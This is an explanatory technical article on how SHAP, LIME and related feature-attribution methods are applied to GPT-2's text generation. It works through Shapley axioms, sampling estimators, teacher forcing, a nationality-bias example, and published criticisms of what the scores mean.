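# SHAP, LIME and other feature attributions on GPT-2 text generation: how they are run and what the scores mean

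## GPT-2 and the idea of a feature attribution

A feature attribution scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to the output. If a classifier labels a film review "positive", words that made that label more likely score above zero, words that made it less likely score below zero, and words that made little difference score near zero. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known attribution methods that don't need access to the model's internals. They change the input, run the model again and measure how much the output changes.

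Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It fits a simple model to a complicated one near a single input. A year later, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which computes its scores using a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players.

LIME and SHAP are designed for models that return a number. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, returns text, which it generates through many separate predictions. People still run both methods on it, and standard software makes this easy. What the scores measure depends on the user's choices or the software's default settings. Experiments are also needed to determine how faithful the scores are, meaning how well they reflect what GPT-2 relied on.

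### The model

GPT-2 is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four sizes of the model. OpenAI released them one after another while it studied how people might misuse them.

| Parameters | Layers | Numbers per token vector | Release |
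|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12 | 768 | February 2019 |
| 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | August 2019 |
| 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | November 2019 |

The parameter counts are the ones OpenAI gave during the release. The original paper gives slightly lower figures, so the model that older work calls "117M" is the 124-million one. All four sizes have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens, the longest stretch of text the model can take in at once. They were trained on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma" points, about 8 million documents after cleaning. GPT-2 therefore learned mostly from ordinary web prose, and a prompt with missing words is unusual input.

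GPT-2 is very weak by current standards. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. For GPT-2 this is two seconds, according to an emptysqua.re review of METR's original paper. METR (2026) estimated 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on a newer set of tasks. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were no longer reliable with its tasks.

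Researchers still use GPT-2 because it is small and open, and because they already know a good deal about how it works internally. Attribution requires running a model hundreds of times on altered prompts and reading its probabilities each time. That rules out some commercial models. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* notes that GPT-5 and Claude return no log probabilities. Anyone can download GPT-2's weights, and Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page showed about 10.1 million downloads of the smallest version in one month in mid-2026.

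A recent experiment is a fair example of this kind of work. It shows why one would want to score the words of a prompt, because the model's success depended on a word that few readers would have expected to matter. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran the smallest GPT-2 on a laptop, using 300 prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model got 79.7% of them right. But when the object was "the keys" instead of a drink or a book, it failed on 42 of 45 prompts, compared with 19 of 255 for the other objects. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% when they redrew the prompts with other random seeds.

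Knowing which word changed the output doesn't necessarily explain how the model got there, even in a model this small. Inside the model, the pair found a component that responded to "keys" and that other researchers' automatic labels linked to cryptography. It seemed to be the cause of the errors, but switching it off left accuracy on those prompts at 4.4%, slightly worse than before.

### From a prompt to a text

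SHAP's own GPT-2 demonstration, *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, uses the prompt "In a shocking finding, scientists discovered a herd of unicorns living in a".

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into 15 tokens. It uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible byte values and repeatedly joins units that often appear next to each other until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while "unicorns" is split into "unic" and "orns". Radford and colleagues blocked merges between letters and punctuation because otherwise "dog", "dog." and "dog!" would each have taken up a place in the vocabulary. Since all text consists of bytes, GPT-2 can assign a probability to any string, including the mangled prompts that attribution methods produce, and it returns no error when a prompt stops making sense.

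The model then turns each token into a vector, 768 numbers long in the smallest version, and passes the vectors through its layers. In each layer an attention step brings information to every position from the positions before it, after which a small network processes each position separately. Information moves only forwards, so the vector at the fifth token depends on the first five tokens and nothing later. The last position is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt, and from its vector the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 vocabulary items. A function named softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{50257}$ into probabilities that sum to one:

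$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little except in comparison with the others.

A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same text on every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the text can vary. Hugging Face shows five different sampled continuations of "Hello, I'm a language model,", one of which mentions compilers. The probabilities for a given prompt do not change from run to run, which is one reason attributions usually explain a probability and not a sampled text.

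Whichever token the rule picks joins the end of the input, and the model runs again, now on 16 tokens. This repeats until the model emits an end-of-text token or the text reaches a set length. Computer scientists call the procedure autoregressive: each prediction takes the earlier ones as input. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the probability of the whole continuation is a product of next-token probabilities:

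$$p(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

### Three scales for one prediction

Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so people usually use the log probability, $\ln p$. The log probability of a continuation is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The SHAP library instead scores GPT-2's next tokens by their log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which compares the chance that a token comes next with the chance that it does not.

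In the unicorn example, GPT-2 gives "cave" a probability of about 0.0514 as the next token. The odds are 0.0514 / 0.9486 = 0.0542, and their natural logarithm is −2.915, the figure in SHAP's output. The log probability is −2.968. The two scales nearly agree for unlikely tokens but diverge for likely ones. At a probability of 0.924, the log probability is −0.08, close to its ceiling of zero, while the log odds are 2.50 and have no upper limit.

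Both logarithmic scales make changes among rare tokens visible. A prompt word that raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 makes it ten times as likely, but the change is barely visible on the plain probability scale. The log odds of token $i$ are $z_i - \ln\sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_j}$, so they depend on the logits of all the other tokens as well as its own. A prompt word can therefore raise the score of "cave" without changing its logit, by lowering the logits of "forest" and "desert".

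### The function that LIME and SHAP share

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, define an attribution method formally as a function that takes a model $f$ and an input $X$ with $d$ features, and returns $d$ scores. A feature here is any part of the input that the method keeps or removes as a unit. Their definition also uses a baseline $B$, which supplies a stand-in for each removed feature. If $D$ is the set of all features and $S$ is some selection from it, then $X_S$ is the input with the features in $S$ intact and stand-ins everywhere else. The model's score on that altered input is

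$$v(S) = f(X_S)$$

LIME and SHAP use only the values of this function to explain the model. The value $v(D)$ is the score on the full input, and the base value $v(\emptyset)$ is the score with every feature removed.

The simplest attribution based on $v$ is feature ablation, which removes one feature, keeps the rest, and takes the difference $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$. This gives misleading scores when features overlap. If a prompt mentions Paris in one place and the French capital in another, removing either mention alone may change nothing, so both score about zero even though the output depends on having at least one of them. Detecting such cases requires removing features in combination. SHAP averages a feature's effect over the different orders in which the features could be added. LIME samples altered inputs and fits a linear surrogate, a weighted sum that approximates the model's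 scores on them. Miglani and colleagues describe one version of SHAP as LIME with particular settings. Trying every combination usually takes too much computation for either method, since even the 15 tokens of the unicorn prompt allow $2^{15}$ = 32,768 selections.

For a sentiment classifier, $v(S)$ is easy to define. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* gives a model with two possible labels the sentence "I like this movie." The log odds of "positive" are 5.161, a probability above 99%. Replacing "like" and "this" with the classifier's mask token, which stands for a missing word, lowers the log odds to 0.600, or about 65%. So $v(S)$ is 0.600 when $S$ keeps "I", "movie" and the full stop. "Positive" is still one of the two labels however many words are masked, and one run of the model gives its score. The two scores can therefore be meaningfully subtracted, and by this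 measure "like this" added 4.561 to the log odds.

The score also depends on what replaces the removed words. When the same notebook replaces "like this" with an ellipsis, the log odds are 4.217, and the classifier still gives a probability of more than 98% that the review is positive. The score for "like this" drops to 0.944, even though the sentence, the model and the removed words are the same.

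### What generated text leaves open

One can apply the classifier method to GPT-2 by treating the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary as classes. Mindful Modeler describes this as picking one token as the class, switching parts of the prompt on and off, and tracking that token's log probability. This seems right for a single prediction. But a generated text is a sequence of predictions, and $v(S)$ is undefined for it until one has chosen which score $f$ returns, which parts of the prompt count as features, and what it means to leave a part out.

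The most obvious thing missing is a score to explain. If GPT-2 runs freely on a shortened prompt, it writes a different text, and one text can't be subtracted from another, so the output being scored has to stay fixed. SHAP's unicorn example fixes the next token and explains the 100 most likely candidates, each with its own set of scores. For "cave", $v(D)$ is −2.915 and $v(\emptyset)$ is −12.574, so the whole prompt raises the token's probability from roughly 3.5 in a million to about 5%. Another SHAP example, *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs*, fixes an entire output sentence, "They love their vodka!", and measures how likely GPT-2 is to produce it, a technique called teacher forcing. A generator needs a new attribution for every token it writes, while a classifier needs only one per input, as Zhao and Shan (2024) stress in *ReAGent*. The number of scores to interpret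 therefore grows quickly, and eight input tokens with six output tokens already make 48.

The tokenizer has already divided the prompt into possible features, but "unic" and "orns" mean little apart, and a user who wants to know about the unicorns would presumably remove both together. Once GPT-2 has written its first token, that token becomes part of the input for the second. One then has to decide whether it can receive a score like any word of the prompt or stays in place throughout, as it does in Mindful Modeler.

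GPT-2 has no mask token, so removing part of a prompt always leaves the model with some other text as input. SHAP's unicorn example replaces the removed text with an ellipsis. Zhao and Shan use a second language model, RoBERTa, to fill the gaps with words that suit the context. Miglani and colleagues prefer a replacement chosen by hand. In a prompt about a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, they replace the city with Seattle. The score for "Palm Coast" then measures how GPT-2 is affected by Dave living there rather than in Seattle. With an ellipsis, the score would measure roughly the effect of naming a city at all.

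## Shapley values and the SHAP library on GPT-2

Once a user has chosen a target, a set of features and a baseline, $v(S)$ gives a number for every selection of words from the prompt. SHAP combines these numbers into one score per word using the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a payout among players that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Here the players are the prompt's words, and the payout is the change in the target from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(D)$.

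Imagine masking the whole prompt and then restoring its words one at a time in a random order. Each word shifts the target by some amount when it returns, and the amount depends on which words are already back. The Shapley value of a word is the average of its shifts over all possible orders. For feature $i$ among $n$ features, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

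The term in square brackets is the shift caused by adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

This formula is the only one that satisfies four properties, usually called axioms. Efficiency means that the scores add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. Symmetry means that two words get the same score if they make the same difference to every selection. The dummy axiom means that a word that never changes the target gets a score of zero. Additivity means that if a target is the sum of two others, each word's score is the sum of its scores for those two. Much of the method's standing comes from this uniqueness, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still introduces Shapley values as the only attribution method with these properties.

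Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a shorter list of properties. Their "local accuracy" is the same as efficiency, and "missingness" requires a score of zero for any feature that the input lacks. "Consistency" requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every selection of features in one model as it does in another, its score in the first model is at least as high.

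### Two games with the same scores

Two invented examples illustrate the averaging. In the first, "hot" and "dog" together raise the log odds of "mustard" by 2, but neither has any effect alone. In the second, the log odds of "Russian" rise by 2 whether the prompt contains "Moscow", "Kremlin" or both.

| Words | $v$ with neither | $v$ with the first | $v$ with the second | $v$ with both | Shapley value of each | Loss from removing one |
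|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hot", "dog" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "Moscow", "Kremlin" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two words can return in only two orders. If "hot" returns first, the target stays at 0 until "dog" raises it to 2. In the other order, "hot" raises it from 0 to 2. Each word therefore contributes 0 in one order and 2 in the other, for an average of 1. In the second game, whichever word returns first raises the target to 2 and the other adds nothing, so each word's average is again 1.

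Those scores are of little use to someone who wants to remove the effect, because all four words score 1 even though deleting "hot" removes all of it and deleting "Moscow" removes none. The spread over orders doesn't distinguish the two games either, because every word contributes 0 in one order and 2 in the other. In the first game the 2 comes when the word is added last, and in the second when it is added first. The interaction, $v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither})$, does distinguish them, since it is +2 for "hot dog" and −2 for "Moscow" and "Kremlin". It is zero when each word adds 1 regardless of the other, which is what most readers would take a score of 1 to mean.

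Removing one word at a time is also flawed, because the losses add up to 4 in the first game and 0 in the second, although the whole effect is 2 in both. But it needs only one extra run of GPT-2 per word, so it is a quick way to check a set of Shapley values. If the loss from removing a word is much larger than its Shapley value, the word probably works together with other words, and if the loss is much smaller, the prompt probably contains a substitute for it.

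*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a general version of the first game. Whenever the target stays at zero until every feature is present, all features receive equal scores. The paper's example is a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the inputs are independent and average zero. With $d$ inputs, each one receives exactly $1/d$ of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest.

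### Estimating the scores

Computing exact Shapley values for a prompt of $n$ tokens requires running the model on all $2^n$ masked versions of the prompt. Eight tokens require 256 versions, which the smallest GPT-2 can run easily, but thirty require more than a billion.

Permutation sampling averages over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each sampled order, the program starts from the fully masked prompt, restores the tokens one by one and records each shift. The shifts within one order always add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, since each step starts where the previous one ended. The estimates therefore have the right total after a single order, so a correct total doesn't show that the program has sampled enough orders. For a 15-token prompt, each order takes 14 new runs, and all orders share the two runs for the empty and full prompts, so a hundred orders take about 1,400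 runs.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits a linear surrogate to masked prompts, as LIME does, with one coefficient for each feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the squared error for each selection $S$ has the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

For an eight-token prompt, a version that keeps or drops just one token has a weight of 0.125. A version that keeps four has a weight of 0.00625, one-twentieth as large. The empty and full prompts have infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model's output exactly on both, so the scores sum to the difference between those two outputs.

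The regression alone would still need all $2^n$ prompts, so Kernel SHAP reduces the number by sampling. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that most selections have very little weight, so Kernel SHAP draws them with probabilities that follow the weights. It also estimates all the scores jointly. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared regression with averaging over sampled orders on two decision trees, one using all of 10 features and the other using 3 of 100, and the regression estimates were much more accurate. Decision trees are very different from GPT-2, so the size of that advantage may not be the same there. Poché's *Generation Demonstration* runs Kernel SHAP on GPT-2 with a different library, Interpreto.

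In the regression view, the information missing from the coefficients in the two games is in the surrogate's errors. With a coefficient of 1 for each word, the surrogate predicts 1 for any prompt that contains only one of the two words. This is 1 too high for "hot" or "dog" alone, where the true value is 0, and 1 too low for "Moscow" or "Kremlin" alone, where it is 2. A user who receives only the coefficients doesn't see these errors.

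For text, the SHAP library normally uses Partition SHAP, which arranges the tokens in a tree and computes Owen values. Like a Shapley value, an Owen value is an average over the orders in which tokens can be restored, but it includes only orders that restore each group's tokens one after another. A balanced tree might split the eight tokens of "I know many people who are Russian." into halves, then pairs, then single tokens. To score "Russian", the program measures how much restoring it shifts the model's output for every combination of the full stop, the block "who are" and the block "I know many people" being present or absent. That makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combinations, compared with $2^7 = 128$ for the Shapley value.

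In a balanced tree, each of the $n$ tokens has $n$ such surroundings, so the running time grows with $n^2$, as given in SHAP's documentation. Many of the masked prompts are used for several tokens, so eight tokens need 44 different prompts instead of 256, and sixteen need 172 instead of 65,536. This reduction requires a balanced tree. If every split separates a single token from the rest, the number of prompts goes back up to $2^n$.

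The scores now depend on the tree as well as on GPT-2. Suppose any one of three words in a prompt is enough to raise the target by 3, and the other two add nothing more. Each word's Shapley value is 1. If a tree pairs the first two words, their Owen values are 0.75 each and the third word's is 1.5, because the method first splits the effect equally between the pair and the third word, then splits the pair's half between its two words. The documentation describes this treatment of groups as an advantage, and for fragments of a word it clearly is one. If "unic" and "orns" form a group, their total score is what "unicorns" would have received as one feature, regardless of GPT-2's output when "orns" appears without "unic".

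### One run for a whole output

All these counts are for one target token, but a generated text contains many. If the output text is fixed, the extra tokens add almost no computation, because one run of GPT-2 scores them all.

The program puts the fixed output directly after the masked prompt and runs the model on both together. Each of GPT-2's predictions depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the position of the last prompt token gives the probabilities for the first output token, the position of the first output token gives those for the second, and so on. SHAP's teacher-forcing class converts the logits at these positions into the log odds of each output token. For a prompt of eight tokens and an output of five, at most 256 runs yield all 40 exact scores. The output tokens are never masked, so a prompt token's score for the fourth output token assumes that GPT-2 has already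 written the first three.

Letting the model write freely on every masked prompt takes far more compute, since each new token needs its own step. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case for question answering over long documents. It scores individual words across ten retrieved documents, using models from Google's T5 family and a single A100 GPU. Permutation sampling with 100 orders took 20.3 hours for one question on the largest model, T5-XXL, and 12.3 hours on T5-large.

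The first remedy was to score the text hierarchically. The program scores whole passages, then sentences only in passages that score above a threshold, then words only in sentences that score above it. With the threshold at 30%, this cut the times to 1.96 hours and 49 minutes. The second remedy uses the fact that many masked prompts produce the same answer. For a question about the first Nobel Prize in Physics, many produce "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and many others produce "Marie Curie". The program stores each new answer in a tree and checks the entire tree in one run of the part of the model that writes the answer. It generates word by word only when the answer is not in the tree. Both remedies together cut the times to 1.10 hours and 10 minutes, about 18 and 74 times faster than with neither.

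Enouen and colleagues also scored whole documents with T5-FiD, a model that encodes each passage separately. Since a passage's encoding doesn't change when other passages are removed, it can be computed once and reused. The time per question fell from 5.25 minutes to 8.51 seconds.

Not all of this would help with GPT-2, which has no separate encoder whose work a program could reuse and cannot take inputs of several thousand tokens because its context is limited to 1,024. Storing earlier answers should work for any model that writes token by token, but it doesn't help when teacher forcing has already fixed the output. The scores also measure something slightly different, because Enouen and colleagues work with plain probabilities instead of their logarithms and count only the increases. They do this because free generation reveals only the few answers that the model produces, and an answer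 that never appears has an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. They improved question answering by using the scores to rerank documents, but they describe their comparison with LIME and other existing methods as limited because running those methods was infeasible.

### Russians and vodka

SHAP's notebook on biased outputs applies teacher forcing to GPT-2 with the prompt "I know many people who are Russian." and the output "They love their vodka!" The notebook supplies this output instead of having GPT-2 generate one. It repeats the calculation with seven other nationalities in place of "Russian" to find out which of them makes "vodka" likely.

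With an ellipsis in place of the prompt, the log odds of "vodka" after "They love their" are −9.297, a probability of about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000. With the full prompt, the log odds are −6.915, a probability of about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. "Russian" scores +2.648, which means that restoring it multiplies the odds of "vodka" by about 14, on average over the orders in which the tokens are restored. The other tokens have little effect: the full stop scores +0.050, "I" +0.036, "people" +0.021, "know" −0.013, "who" −0.062, "many" −0.132 and "are" −0.164.

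The eight scores add up to 2.384, which matches the difference between the full value and the base value (2.382) apart from rounding. This confirms that the numbers are consistent, but not that 2.648 is the right score for "Russian", because the scores for any model with any baseline would pass the same check.

| Nationality | Its score for "vodka" | Log odds of "vodka", full prompt | Probability of "vodka" | Probability of "love" |
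|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | +2.648 | −6.915 | 0.099% | 0.84% |
| Italian | +0.779 | −9.343 | 0.0088% | 1.56% |
| German | +0.726 | −9.481 | 0.0076% | 0.99% |
| Greek | +0.162 | −9.937 | 0.0048% | 1.43% |
| Spanish | −0.028 | −10.247 | 0.0035% | 1.19% |
| Australian | −0.393 | −11.193 | 0.0014% | 1.36% |
| American | −0.519 | −11.330 | 0.0012% | 1.07% |
| Indian | −0.666 | −11.163 | 0.0014% | 0.96% |

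"Russian" scores highest by far on both measures. The odds of "vodka" are 11 times higher after "Russian" than after "Italian", which ranks second, and 83 times higher than after "American".

Further down, the scores no longer match the probabilities. "Italian" scores +0.779, but "vodka" is slightly less likely after the full Italian prompt than after the ellipsis, because the other words lower its probability by more than "Italian" raises it. "Indian" has the lowest score of the eight, while "vodka" is least likely after "American". These mismatches arise because the words in a prompt affect one another. If GPT-2 added up a separate effect for each word, "are" would have the same score in all eight prompts, since it occupies the same place in each. Its score instead ranges from −0.164 beside "Russian" to −0.648 beside "Australian".

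The "Russian" and "American" prompts differ only in that word, and the log odds of "vodka" differ by 4.41 between them. The scores of the two nationality words differ by only 3.17. The remaining 1.25 or so, over a quarter of the gap, comes from differences in the scores of the seven tokens that the prompts share.

The notebook ends with the joke "Russians love their vodka, dont they? :)". The calculation measures GPT-2's predictions, not what Russians drink. Even as a claim about GPT-2, the joke overstates the result, because the notebook supplied the word "love". Of the eight nationalities, "Russian" makes "love" the least likely next word after "They", and it is the only nationality with a negative score for "love". The preference for "vodka" appears once GPT-2 has been given "They love their". The complete sentence is 4.5 times as likely after the Russian prompt as after the Italian one,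 a much smaller lead than for "vodka" alone.

GPT-2 would also almost never write the sentence on its own. The probabilities of the sentence's five tokens after the Russian prompt multiply to about 1 in 2 trillion. That figure may be so low partly because the library tokenizes the output separately from the prompt, so "They" probably reaches GPT-2 without the usual space before it, which makes it a different token.

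In this one sentence frame, GPT-2 gives "vodka" a much higher probability after "Russian" than after seven other nationalities, which fits a stereotype it could easily have picked up from web text. A claim about bias in general would need other frames and other drinks. It would hardly need SHAP, since comparing the nationalities takes only one run of the model on each of the eight full prompts. SHAP also divides the credit within each prompt, but for the lower-ranked nationalities that division is a less reliable guide to which prompt makes "vodka" more likely than the full-prompt probabilities are.

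### Objections to the axioms

The uniqueness proof for the Shapley value shows that there is one fair way to divide the values of a given $v$, but the user has to choose $v$ first. Researchers have published several ways of defining an absent feature, each with its own "unique" Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) conclude in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless, so it does not show that the scores are the correct measure of importance.

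Sundararajan and Najmi mainly criticize the definition that Lundberg and Lee started from, in which $v(S)$ is the model's average output over the cases that match the input on the features in $S$. They tried it on a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes from ten measurements and ignores seven of them. Those seven still received scores, because they are correlated with the ones that the model uses. The scores therefore satisfy the dummy axiom for $v$ but not for the model, which is what the user cares about. After a tiny amount of noise was added to the data, no two patients had any value in common, so any single measurement identified the patient and all ten measurements received identical scores.

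Using an ellipsis to replace absent words avoids this failure on GPT-2, because a word scores zero if swapping it for the ellipsis never changes the target. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend taking the values of absent features from one fixed baseline in this way, and call the method Baseline Shapley. They also prove a new uniqueness theorem for it, which relies on further axioms about numerical features, for example that a temperature should get the same score in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Words have no units, so the theorem adds little for a prompt.

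The user still has to choose the baseline, and in the vodka example that choice greatly changes the score for "Russian". If the baseline is the prompt about Americans instead of an ellipsis, seven of the eight tokens are the same in both prompts and score zero, so "Russian" gets the entire difference, 4.41. With the Italian prompt as baseline, it gets 2.43. Both scores satisfy every axiom, as does the 2.648 from the ellipsis baseline, but each measures the effect of "Russian" relative to a different baseline.

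Kumar and colleagues criticize the axioms, especially additivity. Without it, other rules become possible, such as dividing the total equally among all features that make any difference. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called additivity "mathematically convenient" but "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms, since the sum of two games usually has no clear meaning. They accept that the axiom suits models that add up their inputs. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which most people would accept as a measure of importance. They see no such justification for models in which features interact.

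The objection to additivity is partly answered for generated text, because log probabilities add up over the tokens of a text and the sum of two games therefore has a meaning. Additivity guarantees that a word's scores for the separate tokens add up to its score for the whole text. This holds exactly for log probabilities but only approximately for the log odds that SHAP uses. For "They love their vodka!", the five scores of "Russian" add up to 2.23. This argument only supports adding scores across output tokens. Within the prompt, the scores still don't distinguish the interaction in "hot dog" from the one between "Moscow" and "Kremlin".

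Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry follows from their three properties, but Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a model that multiplies three inputs, each equal to 1. Suppose a method starts from a baseline of zeros, switches the inputs to 1 one at a time, always in the same order, and credits each with the resulting change in the output. The third input gets all the credit and the first two get none. This method satisfies all three properties, but its scores aren't Shapley values.

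*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) deliberately drops symmetry. It averages only over orders that fit what the user knows about cause and effect, restoring causes before their effects. Reading order is an obvious choice for a prompt. In the two games, it would give the full 2 to "dog" in one and to "Moscow" in the other, which distinguishes the games. But it would give "hot" and "Kremlin" nothing, which would mislead a user who had no reason to prefer that order. Kumar and colleagues similarly object that the scores become sensitive to how much the user already knows.

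They also point out that duplicates change the scores of unrelated features. In a model with two features, A and B, the effect of A on its own has a weight of one half in A's score. Adding a copy of B lowers that weight to one third, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Prompts contain many near-copies because ordinary prose is repetitive.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), a paper on logical explanations, shows that even exact Shapley values can give zero to relevant features and credit to irrelevant ones. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

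Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two switches is on, and the first is on and the second is off. The first switch guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. If $v(S)$ averages over equally likely settings of the unknown switches, the Shapley values are 3/8 for the first switch and −1/8 for the second. A defender of the method can reply that −1/8 is sensible because, to someone who doesn't yet know the first switch, learning that the second is off makes an output of 1 less likely. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) holds that some selections of features shouldn't count, and it would exclude this one, where the first switch is unknown. The disagreement is over what a score should measure, so no further proof will settle it. The logical definition of relevance is also hard to apply to GPT-2, because the target is usually a log-odds value that shifts slightly with almost any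 change of wording.

The practical objection from Kumar and colleagues is probably harder to answer. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also cite Weerts and colleagues, who found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Neither study is about generated text, but readers of the vodka notebook could easily make the same mistake, since its coloured words look like a ranking of causes. Kumar and colleagues do accept the scores as a rough guide to what to investigate next.

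## LIME on GPT-2

Like SHAP, LIME scores the words of a prompt by masking some of them, but its scores are the coefficients of a linear surrogate rather than shares of a total. A word's coefficient estimates how much the target would fall if that word were removed from a prompt close to the original. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the surrogate fits, which the user has to check separately.

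### The algorithm

Suppose the target is again the log odds of "vodka" after "They love their", and the features are the eight tokens of "I know many people who are Russian." LIME then works as follows:

1. Draw a number $s$ between 1 and 8 at random, and mask $s$ randomly chosen tokens. A list $z$ of ones and zeros records which tokens are left.
2. Run GPT-2 on the masked prompt and record the target, $y$.
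3. Give the masked prompt a weight $\pi$, which is larger the fewer tokens it has lost.
4. Repeat these steps, 5,000 times by default.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts $y$ from $z$, and report its coefficients as the scores.

With $N$ masked prompts and $n$ features, the last step minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j^2$$

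The first term is the weighted squared error, and the second is a penalty that shrinks the coefficients. The default penalty, $\lambda = 1$, hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also limit the explanation to $K$ words. They select the words with Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the coefficients of those $K$ words by least squares.

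For text, LIME computes the weight of a prompt that has lost $s$ of its $n$ words as

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-s/n})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The kernel width $\nu$ controls how quickly the weights fall as the prompt loses words. Its default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the software.

LIME's text software deletes words and treats all occurrences of a word as one feature. The Captum library, which Miglani and colleagues extended to generative models, instead lets the user define the features and what replaces them. By default, it scores features by their effect on the log probability of the whole output text.

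### The weights that give Kernel SHAP

LIME becomes Kernel SHAP if you drop the penalty and the limit on the number of words, and replace the weights with those Lundberg and Lee derived. LIME's sampler already makes a particular mask rarer when many others have the same size, so each sampled prompt only needs a weight proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$. The table compares the two sets of weights for an eight-token prompt, scaled so that a prompt missing one token has a weight of 1.

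| Tokens masked | LIME's default weight | Kernel SHAP's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | infinite |

Kernel SHAP gives a prompt with only one token left as much weight as a prompt with one token missing, while LIME gives the first about 27 times less weight than the second. LIME also nearly ignores the fully masked prompt, which is probably the least natural input, so its scores, unlike Kernel SHAP's, needn't add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. Lundberg and Lee consider this a defect, but LIME's weights seem more sensible for someone who wants to know what small edits to a prompt would do.

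### Why the fit belongs with the scores

In the two games from the previous section, "hot" and "dog" work only together, while either "Moscow" or "Kremlin" is enough, yet all four words have a Shapley value of 1. An unpenalized least-squares fit that gives the four versions of each prompt equal weight also gives every word a slope of 1:

| Words present | "hot", "dog": true value | Surrogate | "Moscow", "Kremlin": true value | Surrogate |
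|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either one | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The two surrogates differ only in the intercept, which is −0.5 for "hot dog" and +0.5 for the other pair. Both are wrong by 0.5 on every version. In both games, the squared errors add up to 1 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 3. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the surrogate explains, is therefore 2/3 in both.

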